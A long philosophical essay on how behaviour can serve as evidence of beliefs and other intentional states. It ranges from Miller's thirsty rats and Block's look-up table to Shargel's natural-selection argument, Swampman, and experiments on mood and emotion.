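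The psychologist Neal Miller made a well-known case for such variables in 1959, using thirst in rats. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or is injected with salt solution. Each of these affects how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine we must add to the water before it stops drinking. Connecting each cause directly to each effect takes 3 × 3 = 9 links, while connecting them through thirst takes only 3 + 3 = 6. The difference grows with the number of causes and effects, but with two of each, both approaches need four links.

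We can also use thirst to make a prediction that we can't make from the list of nine links. Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt make rats drink the same amount. If both work only by making rats thirsty, the two groups must be equally thirsty, so they should also press the bar equally fast and put up with the same amount of quinine. If the nine links are separate, we have no reason to expect the groups to match on all three measures.

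Such predictions can fail. In 1950, Miller and two colleagues studied rats that overate because of damage to part of the hypothalamus. Their food intake alone would have suggested unusual hunger, but they worked less hard for food than normal rats did and were more easily put off by quinine. So a single state of hunger could not explain all the effects of the damage.

We can test Jane's belief in the same way. A forecast, a dark sky or a neighbour's remark might make her expect rain, and she might then take an umbrella, bring in the washing and tell her son to wear boots. If one belief causes all three acts, a sunny forecast that makes her leave the umbrella at home should also make her leave the washing on the line. If she brings the washing in anyway, she probably had another reason.

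### When the evidence favours a hidden state

Counting links shows that one explanation is simpler, but this doesn't show that it is any better. Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, uses statistics to explain why simplicity matters. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit old data closely, but some of what it fits is accidental and will not recur. In 1974 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how well a model will predict new data is

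log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here L(M) is the model with its adjustable parameters set to make the existing data as probable as possible, and k is the number of those parameters.

Sober applies this to experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. Subordinates tended to take food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but a transparent barrier had no such effect. They also preferred food that the dominant had not seen the experimenters hide. One model explains these results by the subordinate's belief about whether the dominant saw the food. It has two adjustable numbers: the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw it, and the probability that it does so if it believes the dominant did not. A rival model gives the subordinate separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and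 needs six adjustable numbers.

The rival model has four more adjustable numbers than the simpler one, so it scores better only if it makes the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable. In the simpler model, chimpanzees have beliefs about what others have seen, which are more sophisticated than the states they have in the rival model. Sober concludes that we should not always prefer the explanation that attributes the less sophisticated states.

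A good score doesn't show that the hidden state exists. Akaike's formula estimates predictive accuracy, and a model known to be false can sometimes predict better than a true one. Clatterbuck, in *Using causal models to think about mindreading*, therefore argues that comparing scores reveals the advantages of intervening variables but gives no way to test for them.

Sober proposed a test in *Black box inference* (1998), and the philosopher Kristin Andrews discusses a later version in *Snipping or Editing?* (2016). In earlier experiments, chimpanzees could steal food through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, or through a quiet or a noisy trapdoor. They overwhelmingly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. Sober suggests giving the same chimpanzees both tasks close together. If a single belief about being noticed guides both choices, chimpanzees that choose the opaque tunnel should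 be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor than those that choose the transparent tunnel. If they have only learned two separate rules, their choice of tunnel should not help predict their choice of trapdoor.

Suppose 80% of chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel and 80% choose the quiet trapdoor (these numbers are invented). About 64% will choose both if the choices are independent, but 80% will if the same state completely determines both choices.

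Andrews objects that a concept unrelated to minds could produce the same correlation. A chimpanzee could learn that stealing fails when a competitor *detects* it, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid, without having any idea that the competitor has a mind. So the correlation would be evidence of a common state, but it would not show what the content of that state is. General alertness could also improve a chimpanzee's performance on both tasks, so a third task unrelated to competitors would be useful.

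### Bennett's unity condition

Even a well-supported intermediate state need not be mental. Much of what Miller called thirst might turn out to be the concentration of salt in the rat's blood. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a further condition for attributing beliefs and desires to an animal. A single intentional account must cover some class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. The intentional account is that the animal does what it thinks will achieve a certain kind of goal. A mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory stimulus to one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable parameters.

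A thermostat fails this test because we can explain what it does without mentioning a goal. Its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. We could also say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees and thinks that closing the switch will warm it, but this explains nothing more, so Bennett rejects it as false.

An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, and many sights, smells and sounds can prompt this behaviour. The only thing these situations have in common is that each gives the animal evidence that something it can do will bring it food. If we describe them this way, we can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if we can't predict which movements it will make.

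Each of those movements presumably has a deeper and more precise chemical explanation. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) argues that talking about beliefs is still justified because it reveals what the movements have in common, which the separate chemical explanations would leave out. This is a better justification than our ignorance of the chemistry, because it would still apply if we knew the chemistry.

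Bennett also explains how to test whether an animal's alarm call is a simple response to a stimulus. Suppose it calls whenever a dark patch appears against a clear sky. We should present the patch in different circumstances and look for other things that set off the call. If we find dozens of triggers with nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator, we have reason to say that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby. We lose that reason if all the triggers involve one faint smell, because the call could then be a simple response to the smell.

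The condition is a matter of degree. If a simple causal link between a fly's position and the movement of a chameleon's tongue explains how the animal catches flies, we have little reason to say that the chameleon wants the fly. Ewert's toads may be a similar case, since a stripe's size and its orientation relative to its direction of movement explain much of whether a toad turns towards it.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have beliefs about them. Bennett replies that such a creature satisfies his condition for having beliefs if it makes one kind of movement in response to many different clues. If it makes that movement in response to only one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it thinks. Donald Davidson worried that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs merely because we discovered how it worked. According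 to Bennett, the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, regardless of whether we know about it.

A harder problem is how to count mechanisms, since a brain is in some sense one mechanism and a thermostat has several parts. Bennett's definition in terms of stimuli and movements helps, but it also means that a heating system that lit stoves, closed curtains and shut windows in response to many different signs of cold would come closer to having beliefs than an ordinary thermostat. Bennett seems willing to accept this, since he denies that his condition has anything to do with the difference between animals and artefacts.

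### Patterns in behaviour or states inside

In *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, Christina Cameron (2013) imagines explorers on another planet finding creatures that seem to have beliefs and desires, and asks whether a creature must have a particular kind of internal organisation to think. Fodor holds that it must, and Daniel Dennett disagrees.

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature and the state of the computer's parts. From the *design stance*, we use knowledge of its program and assume that it works as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we ask which move would be most rational given its goals and information. The best chess computers were already too complex in 1971 for the first two methods to be practical, so an opponent's best hope was to treat them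 as rational players.

We do the same with animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. To predict this, we have to assume that the mouse will act sensibly on what it has seen, but we don't need to know how its brain works. Davidson also made rationality central to interpretation.

In 1971 Dennett said only that attributing beliefs to such systems explains and predicts their behaviour, leaving open whether they really had beliefs. By 1987 he held the stronger view, quoted by Cameron, that to believe something just is to be a system to which the most predictive interpretation attributes that belief. He later defended the reality of the patterns that such interpretations pick out. As Sober explains, Dennett counts a sequence as having a pattern if a rule shorter than the sequence can generate it. A thousand digits that alternate between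 0 and 1 have a pattern, because "alternate 0 and 1 a thousand times" is much shorter than the list. Similarly, knowing what Jane believes and wants saves us from listing her movements one by one.

Fodor thinks that something inside Jane must explain the pattern. On his view, she has internal representations in a "language of thought", and believing that it will rain is having a representation that means this and plays the right role in causing her other thoughts and actions. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had drawn a related distinction when they objected to treating "intervening variables" and "hypothetical entities" as the same thing. The first term could just summarise relations between things we observe, while the second implies that something exists inside the animal.

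The main argument for Fodor's view, which Braddon-Mitchell used against behaviourism, is that beliefs seem to cause behaviour and so can't consist in it. The main argument for Dennett's view is that we often attribute beliefs successfully without finding any matching representation. He described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know about how the program played, although it contained no such instruction.

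Fodor replied that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must represent what it is thinking about. The chess program represented the queen and the board, though it had no instruction to bring out its queen. This seems right about chess programs, but it doesn't show that everything with beliefs must work the same way.

### Block's look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It could pass as a person for the whole hour. Because the machine only looks up answers, Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it.

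If Block is right, no amount of intelligent behaviour guarantees that a system thinks. But his conclusion is weaker than Fodor's. As Cameron points out, Block argues that certain kinds of processing can't amount to thought, but declines to say which kind thought requires. One could therefore accept his argument and still reject the language of thought.

One reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine, but this doesn't answer him, because he is attacking a claim about what thinking is. An impossible machine can be a counterexample to that claim as long as we can coherently describe it. The reply does give us a good reason not to worry about meeting such a machine. If the person could sensibly type any of 1,000 things at each turn, and an hour allows 30 turns, the list would need at least 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

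A second reply is based on the machine's history. Its programmers thought of all the answers in advance, so the intelligence in the conversation is theirs, much as the wit in a recorded comedy show belongs to the comedian. But accepting this reply means giving up the idea that behaviour alone is enough, because two machines could then behave identically while only one was thinking.

Cameron accepts that the machine thinks. On her version of interpretationism, a being has a thought if and only if we can interpret it as having that thought, and she argues that we should distrust our intuition that the machine is an exception. Her position is consistent and avoids ruling out aliens as thinkers just because their insides are unfamiliar. But it also implies that searching a long enough list would count as thinking, which most people who hear of the machine find incredible.

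Block's objection is much weaker against using behaviour as *evidence*. Because the full list is too big to exist, someone who gives sensible answers to unexpected questions for an hour is almost certainly not looking them up. Short or predictable conversations are weaker evidence, since a traveller with a phrase book can order coffee in a language he doesn't understand. An observer should therefore ask varied questions that nobody could have prepared for.

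Looking inside the machine would provide further evidence. Suppose a technician changes one line of the list so that the machine denies that Paris has a river in one conversation. It would still direct people to the Seine in every other conversation, because the programmers stored each answer separately. If Jane stopped believing that Paris had a river, she would also stop believing that it had river boats and stop looking for a riverside hotel.

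## The argument from natural selection

Philosophers who base intentionality on consciousness or on norms can deny that every intentional state must affect behaviour. Shargel replies briefly that behavioural criteria make sense for anyone who assumes naturalism and assumes that we acquired the capacity for intentional states through natural selection. He argues that "if intentionality is an adaptation then we should expect it to influence behavior".

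### The argument in premises

With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The capacity for intentional states is part of the natural world.
2. It is an adaptation, meaning that it exists because earlier versions of it helped their bearers to reproduce.
3. Natural selection can favour such a capacity only through what its bearers do.
4. The capacity was useful because it helped its bearers to fit their behaviour to particular things.
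5. So the states it produces should normally affect behaviour in ways specific to their objects.

Shargel's premise about naturalism claims only that minds arose through natural processes, so he can use "belief" without defining it. Some philosophers use "naturalising" for a more demanding project, which is to define words like "belief" and "represents" without using other words for mental states. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that nothing terrible would follow if this project failed. Philosophers can't define "pig" exactly either, but there are still pigs. They may never define "shot" or "died", but Booth's shot still caused Lincoln's death.

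We should also interpret "what its bearers do" broadly. Fright raises an animal's heart rate. This change isn't behaviour in the ordinary sense, but it helps the animal mainly by preparing it to run or fight.

Shargel never says that the capacity was useful for fitting behaviour to particular things. Without this premise, his argument shows only that intentional states influence behaviour somehow. Suppose hunger made an animal restless without making it any more interested in food than in anything else. A restless animal covers more ground and comes across more food, so natural selection could favour this kind of hunger.

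### Leopards and eagles

A simple example shows when object-specific influence is worth having. Suppose leopards and eagles are equally likely to attack a monkey. Climbing a tree saves it from leopards but exposes it to eagles, and hiding in a bush does the reverse. The right response leaves the monkey's chances of reproducing unchanged, and the wrong response reduces them by 10, in arbitrary units.

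A monkey that always climbs responds wrongly to half of the attacks, so an attack reduces its fitness by 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. Another monkey has one state that leopards trigger and another that eagles trigger, and these lead it to the right response 90% of the time. An attack reduces its fitness by 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, and growing and running the extra brain tissue reduces it further. The predator-specific states are therefore worth having if this further reduction is less than 4.

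More generally, they are worth having if

k < w(p − e)

where k is the upkeep per attack, w is the cost of a wrong response, p is the share of attacks that come from the rarer predator, and e is how often the states lead to the wrong response. In the example, w(p − e) = 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4. If only 5% of attacks came from eagles, always climbing would cost just 0.5, and a monkey that tried to tell the predators apart would lose more through its mistakes than it gained.

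Now suppose the monkey can also freeze, and that freezing costs only 0.5 against either predator.

| Strategy | Leopard attacks | Eagle attacks | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always climb | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Respond to the particular predator | 1 | 1 | 1 + upkeep |
| Freeze when any predator appears | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + upkeep |

A single state that any predator can trigger can be better than two separate states for leopards and eagles, provided it is no harder to maintain. Natural selection would then favour the single state, even though it would influence behaviour in the same way for both predators. An emotion that had the same effect on a person's response to every threat could be useful for the same reason.

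So natural selection gives us reason to expect object-specific influence only where different objects need different responses. If climbing works against all leopards, the monkey gains nothing from a state about one leopard in particular. Individuals matter more in dealings with other monkeys, since a monkey that shares food will do better if it remembers which neighbours shared with it. Shargel asks whether Susan's anger has an influence specific to Janet, so his argument needs cases like food sharing, in which our ancestors benefited from treating one person differently from another.

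### From a capacity to a single state

Even if the *capacity* for intentional states is an adaptation, most individual states are not. Natural selection presumably favoured our capacity for language, but it doesn't follow that each sentence helps its speaker reproduce. Similarly, Sam can believe that there is a pen on her desk even though our ancestors evolved the ability to form beliefs long before pens existed. The retired teacher's belief that a man called Hale once owned her house may never be useful to her.

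The conclusion includes the word "normally" because a capacity that spread by natural selection can still produce many idle states, as long as enough of the others are useful. It would not have spread if it had never produced states with useful effects.

A whole class of states could also be an exception. Beliefs and anger may have evolved at different times and for different reasons. If so, we can't assume that anger works the way beliefs do, and we have to ask separately whether anger was useful because it changed how people treated whoever provoked them.

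Adaptations can also lose the effects that made them useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the emu, which has small wings but can't fly, although its ancestors' forelimbs evolved for flight. Some philosophers therefore consider only recent selection when determining a trait's function. Shargel's argument needs a similar restriction, because intentional states that helped our distant ancestors might no longer affect what we do. This is implausible for beliefs and desires, which we rely on every day to predict one another, but the argument from selection alone doesn't rule it out.

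Shargel also turns an expectation into a criterion. We should expect a bird to fly, but a penguin is still a bird even though it doesn't. Shargel claims that a state with no object-specific influence has no particular object, which goes further than saying that such a state would be surprising.

We can make the weaker claim precise with invented numbers. Suppose careful testing detects specific effects in 95% of states that have particular objects, and falsely detects them in 10% of states that do not. Suppose also that, before testing, we think anger is equally likely to have a particular object or to lack one. If we test it and find no specific effect, the probability that it has a particular object falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. If testing detected only 60% of the real cases, the probability would fall to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90), or about 31%.

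The argument from natural selection gives a reason to think that the real figure is high, at least for states whose objects required different responses. It therefore supports treating object-specific influence as evidence of an intentional state, but not as part of what it is to have one.

### Aboutness as a by-product

Not every feature of an organism is an adaptation. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen in it, and its colour probably did nothing for our ancestors. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of forgetting this. They compared such features to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that form between arches whenever they hold up a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces for them.

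If aboutness is a spandrel, a by-product of selection for other traits, we can't infer its effects from its usefulness. Shargel's argument is conditional, so this wouldn't refute it but would make it irrelevant to us.

The best reply is that the capacity for beliefs and desires seems to require too much energy, and to be too well organised, to be a by-product. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and an animal whose brain used less would have an advantage if the extra energy did nothing useful. Beliefs also work together with desires in an orderly way, as Sam's belief about the pen does, and natural selection is the best explanation we have for such organisation.

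This reply works better for the capacity as a whole than for every use people make of it. Our ability to think about prime numbers is probably a by-product of abilities that were useful for other things. But thoughts about prime numbers still influence what a mathematician writes down, so a by-product can pass Shargel's test too.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) distinguishes the dispute over how many traits are adaptations from the dispute over what natural selection can explain. Suppose a mutation gives one of two siblings a useful trait. The sibling without it dies young, and the other has a daughter who inherits it. Sober would explain the daughter's trait by mutation and inheritance, because her uncle's death made no difference to what she inherited. On his view, natural selection explains why the trait is common in the population but not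 why she has it. Karen Neander replies that selection can help explain an individual's traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

Shargel's argument requires that the capacity spread because of what it did. Sober and Neander both allow for that, so he doesn't have to side with either.

### Plantinga's argument that selection ignores content

A more radical objection is that the brain produces useful behaviour, and what its states are about makes no difference to that behaviour. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses this idea in Internet Infidels' *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (2007) to argue that people who believe in both naturalism and evolution are not justified in trusting their own minds.

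Plantinga says that for a materialist, a belief must be something like a structure of neurons. It has physical properties, such as how fast the neurons fire, and it also has a content. If the same structure had kept its physical properties but had a different content, the same impulses would have travelled down the same nerves and moved the same muscles. If content therefore plays no part in causing behaviour, it is "invisible to evolution", and natural selection can't have favoured creatures whose beliefs were true.

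Plantinga puts rough numbers on this. Let R be the claim that our beliefs are mostly true, and C the claim that content helps to cause behaviour. Assuming naturalism and evolution throughout,

P(R) = P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)

He suggests that the probability of R is 0.9 if content helps to cause behaviour (C) and 0.2 if it doesn't, and he gives C a probability of 0.3. The overall probability of R is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41, so our beliefs are more likely than not to be unreliable. He grants that we may be unable to estimate these probabilities, but thinks this would be just as damaging.

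Shargel's argument doesn't require our beliefs to be true. Plantinga imagines a tribe whose members think everything is a witch. They believe "this witch is good to eat" about some things and "that witch is likely to eat me" about others. If there are no witches, all these beliefs are false, but the tribe still eats what is edible and runs from what is dangerous. Their beliefs therefore have the kind of object-specific influence that Shargel is looking for.

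Another of Plantinga's examples is a bigger problem for Shargel. In *Against “Sensible” Naturalism*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Draper, Plantinga (2007) imagines a man who is in the bath with an alligator but believes he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. His nervous system registers the alligator and makes him leap out, so his false belief does him no harm. Plantinga compares this to the way our bodies regulate blood pressure without any beliefs about it. Plantinga even allows that the man leaps *because* of the content of his belief. If so, a belief about mangoes has an effect specific to alligators, and an observer who used Shargel's test would conclude that the belief was about the alligator.

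We can easily imagine one mismatch like this, but a mind full of them is much harder to imagine. Suppose the man wants another mango. If he believes he is under a mango tree, he should reach up. If he believes the tree is about to fall, he should move away. To keep him alive, his belief would have to combine with every desire he might have to produce behaviour that suits a bath with an alligator in it. We would then have no clear reason to call it a belief about mangoes.

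Law makes a related reply in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* (2012). He thinks there are conceptual links between what a belief is about and what it leads people to do. For instance, a state that regularly sends Sam to her desk when she needs a pen can't be the belief that her pen is in the car. If such links exist, natural selection will favour true beliefs even if content itself causes nothing, because it will favour brain states that lead to successful behaviour, and those states will tend to have true contents.

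This seems a good answer to Plantinga, but Shargel can't use it without weakening his own argument. He appealed to natural selection to persuade philosophers who doubt that states with objects must influence behaviour in specific ways. If he has to assume a conceptual link between content and behaviour to make the appeal work, he is assuming most of what they doubt.

Shargel would do better to question Plantinga's claim that the same brain state could have had a different content. Many materialists think that having a certain content just *is* having certain physical properties, so changing the content means changing those properties too. Plantinga replies that the properties would be equally useful whether the belief was true or false. Even if he is right about truth, content would still influence behaviour, which is all that Shargel needs.

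### Dretske's soprano

Fred Dretske tried to answer the worry about content without assuming that content is identical to anything in the brain. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that he illustrated the problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass would have broken even if the words she sang had no meaning. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, gives the similar example of a $20 bill. A shopkeeper accepts it because of how it looks, so a good forgery would work just as well. Perhaps beliefs, too, move our muscles only because of their physical properties.

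Dretske's answer relies on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which he illustrates in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the *triggering cause* of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are the *structuring causes*, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, say, printing a page. Dretske accepts that biological events trigger our behaviour, but thinks that facts about what our states represent can be structuring causes of it.

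Learning shows how this could happen. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar when a light is on, but not when it is off.

- Before training, some state in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. It *indicates* the light, but it has no effect on pressing.
- During training, the rat gets food when it presses in that state and nothing when it presses in other states.
- These rewards strengthen the connection between the state and the movement, until the state makes a hungry rat press.

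This state now causes pressing, while other states in the rat's brain do not, because it indicated the light and pressing was rewarded only when the light was on. If the state had indicated a smell that had nothing to do with food, the rewards would not have made it a cause of pressing. What the state indicated therefore helps to explain why it causes pressing. The soprano's case is different, because the meaning of her words played no part in making glass fragile.

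Dretske's account also helps the argument move from a general capacity to a particular state. Natural selection can't have prepared Sam for pens, but it could have given her an ability to learn, and learning can then connect each new state to behaviour that suits what the state indicates. States that come to influence behaviour in this way will usually have object-specific effects, because the rewards during learning depended on particular conditions.

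Lalor complains that Dretske accepts too small a role for meaning. On any particular occasion, a state with the same physical properties but no meaning would also have made the rat press. Meaning explains the general pattern of behaviour but not any individual act. Lalor thinks we can do better if we don't look for a belief's causal powers entirely inside the head. He imagines Thrifty Theo, who wants to buy charcoal briquets but couldn't tell you what they are. He gets them because he can look up a dealer in the phone book, and the dealer knows what they are. The power of Theo's desire to get him briquets therefore depends partly on other people.

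Lalor may be right, but the argument from selection depends only on the general pattern. Natural selection and learning both act over many occasions, and they explain why a certain kind of state came to have a certain kind of effect.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects to treating reasons as causes. Dretske had compared a thermostat, which turns on the heating because the room gets colder, with a duke who stands up because the queen comes in. In Dutch, a speaker can use "doordat" but not "aangezien" for the thermostat's "because", and "aangezien" but not "doordat" for the duke's. This shows that Dutch speakers distinguish reasons from mere mechanical causes, but not that the duke's reason played no part in causing him to stand. If it played no part, it is hard to see why it would explain his standing up.

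Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a further reason not to leave content out. Even if we could identify the cause of a piece of behaviour in purely neural terms, we would not understand why that neural activity produces behaviour of that kind unless we knew what it was about. We could list every nerve impulse that moves a monkey's limbs and still not know that the monkey climbs because of leopards.

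### Fodor on properties that occur together

Suppose all the spotted cats in a forest are leopards. A monkey that climbs when it sees a leopard also climbs when it sees a spotted cat, and it escapes just as often under either description. Did natural selection favour the monkey's state for responding to leopards or for responding to spotted cats?

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argues that natural selection can't settle such questions. His own example is whether frogs snap at flies or at black dots. He distinguishes selection from selection *for*. If nature selects monkeys that respond to leopards, it also selects monkeys that respond to spotted cats, because they are the same monkeys. But it doesn't follow that nature selects them *for* responding to spotted cats.

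We can find out which trait a human breeder is selecting for by asking what she wants. Fodor imagines Granny, who grows zinnias for the market and breeds from the ones that sell best. These happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and doesn't care about roots. If zinnias with short roots sold better, she would breed those. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor thinks we can't find out what it selects for in the same way. Biologists who talk about what Mother Nature intended are treating natural selection as if it were a breeder with intentions.

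Sober had suggested in the 1980s that causes could replace Granny's intentions. He described a toy in which a child shakes balls through a series of holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because size, not colour, determines whether a ball gets through. We can establish this without supposing that the toy wants anything, since the small balls would still fall through if we painted them red.

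This seems right about the balls, but it helps less with the monkey. The spots set off the monkeys' climbing, and climbing was useful because the animal was dangerous, so natural selection could have favoured the state for its connection to either the spots or the danger. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists fourteen works that try to solve this problem for a naturalistic theory of content, and the dispute continues.

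Fodor's argument only slightly weakens Shargel's. Whether the monkey's state is about leopards or spotted cats, it should make the monkey climb when a leopard appears and not when an eagle does. Natural selection can therefore give us reason to expect object-specific influence, even if we can't infer from it exactly what the object is. Seeing how the monkey responds to a harmless spotted cat might then narrow down the possibilities.

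### Why the argument does not require teleosemantics

Some philosophers use natural selection to explain what makes a mental state about something. According to teleosemantics, what a state is about depends at least partly on the function of that state or of the systems that produce or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these philosophers usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it for doing. The heart's function is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past.

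This theory is attractive because it allows states to be mistaken. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't do so. Similarly, a state can have the function of occurring when a cat is nearby, even on an occasion when crumpled paper sets it off. On this theory, the state is then about cats, and on that occasion it is mistaken.

Shargel says that his criterion is neutral about teleosemantics. If intentionality is an adaptation, that explains how we came to have it, but it is compatible with many views about what intentionality consists in. Eyesight is an adaptation too, but few people would say that seeing *consists in* having ancestors who benefited from sight. For example, someone who thinks a state is about whatever normally causes it can still agree that the capacity for such states evolved because it was useful.

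This neutrality also protects Shargel from a charge of circularity. Fodor points out that if a state's content is simply whatever natural selection favoured the state for, we can't cite that content to explain why natural selection favoured the state. A defender of teleosemantics might answer that hearts have a similar history. Natural selection favoured early hearts for pumping blood, and pumping blood became their function as a result. Likewise, early states might have guided behaviour usefully before they were strictly about anything. But then the ancestors who first benefited from such states did not yet have intentional states. Since Shargel doesn't define content by its history, he can simply say that creatures with intentional states did better than creatures without them.

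Shargel also does not need to answer Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that teleosemantics explains a relation between an animal and its surroundings that falls short of content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection requires content to be capable of being true or false and fine-grained enough to separate different ways of thinking about the same thing. The objection succeeds only if teleosemantics has to meet both requirements. Even if no theory based on selection could meet them, that would not affect Shargel's position.

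### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and sits down at his desk. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics seems to imply that none of his states has a function and therefore that none is about anything. Davidson agreed that Swampman has no thoughts, but many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports informal conversations with naturalistic colleagues who did not accept teleosemantics, and Swampman was their most important reason.

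Defenders of teleosemantics reply that their theory is about how content works in the real world, so our intuitions about impossible coincidences don't matter much. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) describes a case that helps their view seem less strange. A man has a heart attack just as a duplicate of him appears in a swamp. The man's heart is failing to do what hearts are for. The duplicate's heart is in the same physical condition, but it has no history that would give it a function, so it isn't clear that anything is wrong with it. If the duplicate's heart can't malfunction, perhaps his beliefs can't be false, and states that can't be false may not be beliefs.

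Swampman easily passes Shargel's test. If Davidson believed there was a pen in his desk drawer, Swampman has a physically identical state that will guide him in the same way. An observer would have as much reason to attribute the belief to Swampman as to Davidson.

But Shargel's argument from natural selection doesn't apply to Swampman, because Swampman's capacity for such states is not an adaptation. His behaviour shows that a creature could have states with object-specific influence for no evolutionary reason. Natural selection gives us a reason to expect such states in creatures that evolved.

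A defender of teleosemantics can therefore use Shargel's test too, and treat Swampman as a case where the evidence is misleading. Lalor compares the test to the saying that if something looks, walks and quacks like a duck, it is a duck. The saying is good advice because things that quack like ducks are almost always ducks, but it would be wrong about a perfect copy of a duck made by lightning. Those who think Swampman has beliefs can also use the test, and hold that it gives the right answer about him.

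Lalor agrees with teleosemantics that states need the right kind of causal history to be about anything, but thinks Swampman could acquire one within moments of coming into existence. Suppose Davidson was about to wave away a fly when the lightning struck, so that his duplicate begins by waving a hand. Swampman will soon stop if there is no fly in the swamp, but if there is one, he will follow it with his eyes and keep waving *because* it is there. Lalor thinks that by then Swampman's state is about the fly.

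## Do emotions pass the test?

When Susan snaps at Sue after arguing with Janet, most people would still say she is angry at Janet, not Sue. Most philosophers and psychologists would agree, although *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions* notes the common opinion that a person can be anxious or depressed without the feeling being about anything.

Shargel thinks anger and fear are like this too. On his view, Susan's anger makes every offence seem worse, and Janet's offence has no special status. He makes this claim only about "basic" emotions such as anger, fear and happiness, and leaves open whether it extends to guilt and shame. His evidence comes from experiments on how people's feelings affect their judgements of unrelated things.

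### Rainy days and a room built for monkeys

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments on whether people's mood affects how satisfied they say they are with their lives. In the first, 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that the experimenters told some students that the room had made earlier participants feel tense and depressed, told others that it had made them elated, and told the rest nothing.

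Students who described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives than those who described a happy one. But sadness did not have this effect on students who could blame it on the room. Happy students gave much the same answers whatever they had heard about the room.

In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People said they were less satisfied on rainy days, but only if the interviewer had not first drawn their attention to the weather.

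Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their mood as information. Someone judging her life as a whole implicitly asks herself how she feels about it, and mistakes her gloom about the rain for an answer. If she realises that the rain caused her gloom, she disregards it. The main rival theory was that sad people judge their lives harshly because sad memories come to mind more easily. That theory does not easily explain the first experiment, because all the sad students had just spent time on a sad memory, and blaming the room for their mood should not have made them forget it.

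These results don't yet help Shargel, because they concern moods. Schwarz and Clore point out that we are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. They think an emotion carries information about its source, so people are less likely to mistake it for a response to something else. Anger may therefore affect unrelated judgements mostly after it has faded into an irritable mood that no longer has a particular source. Someone who believes emotions have objects can accept all of this.

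### How well the mood effects have held up

Later researchers have not been able to reproduce the result of the famous weather experiment. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) discusses a study that matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey and found practically no effect on life satisfaction. Another study, of a million Americans, found no effect either, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original difference between sunny and rainy days was also suspiciously large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. In other research, the difference between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed was about 1.5 points.

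Schwarz objected that the 1983 experiment was about misattributing moods, whereas the large surveys did not measure mood. This is a fair point about the mood-as-information theory, which Simonsohn agrees may still be correct. But if rain barely changes people's moods, it is hard to see how rain could have such a large effect on their answers.

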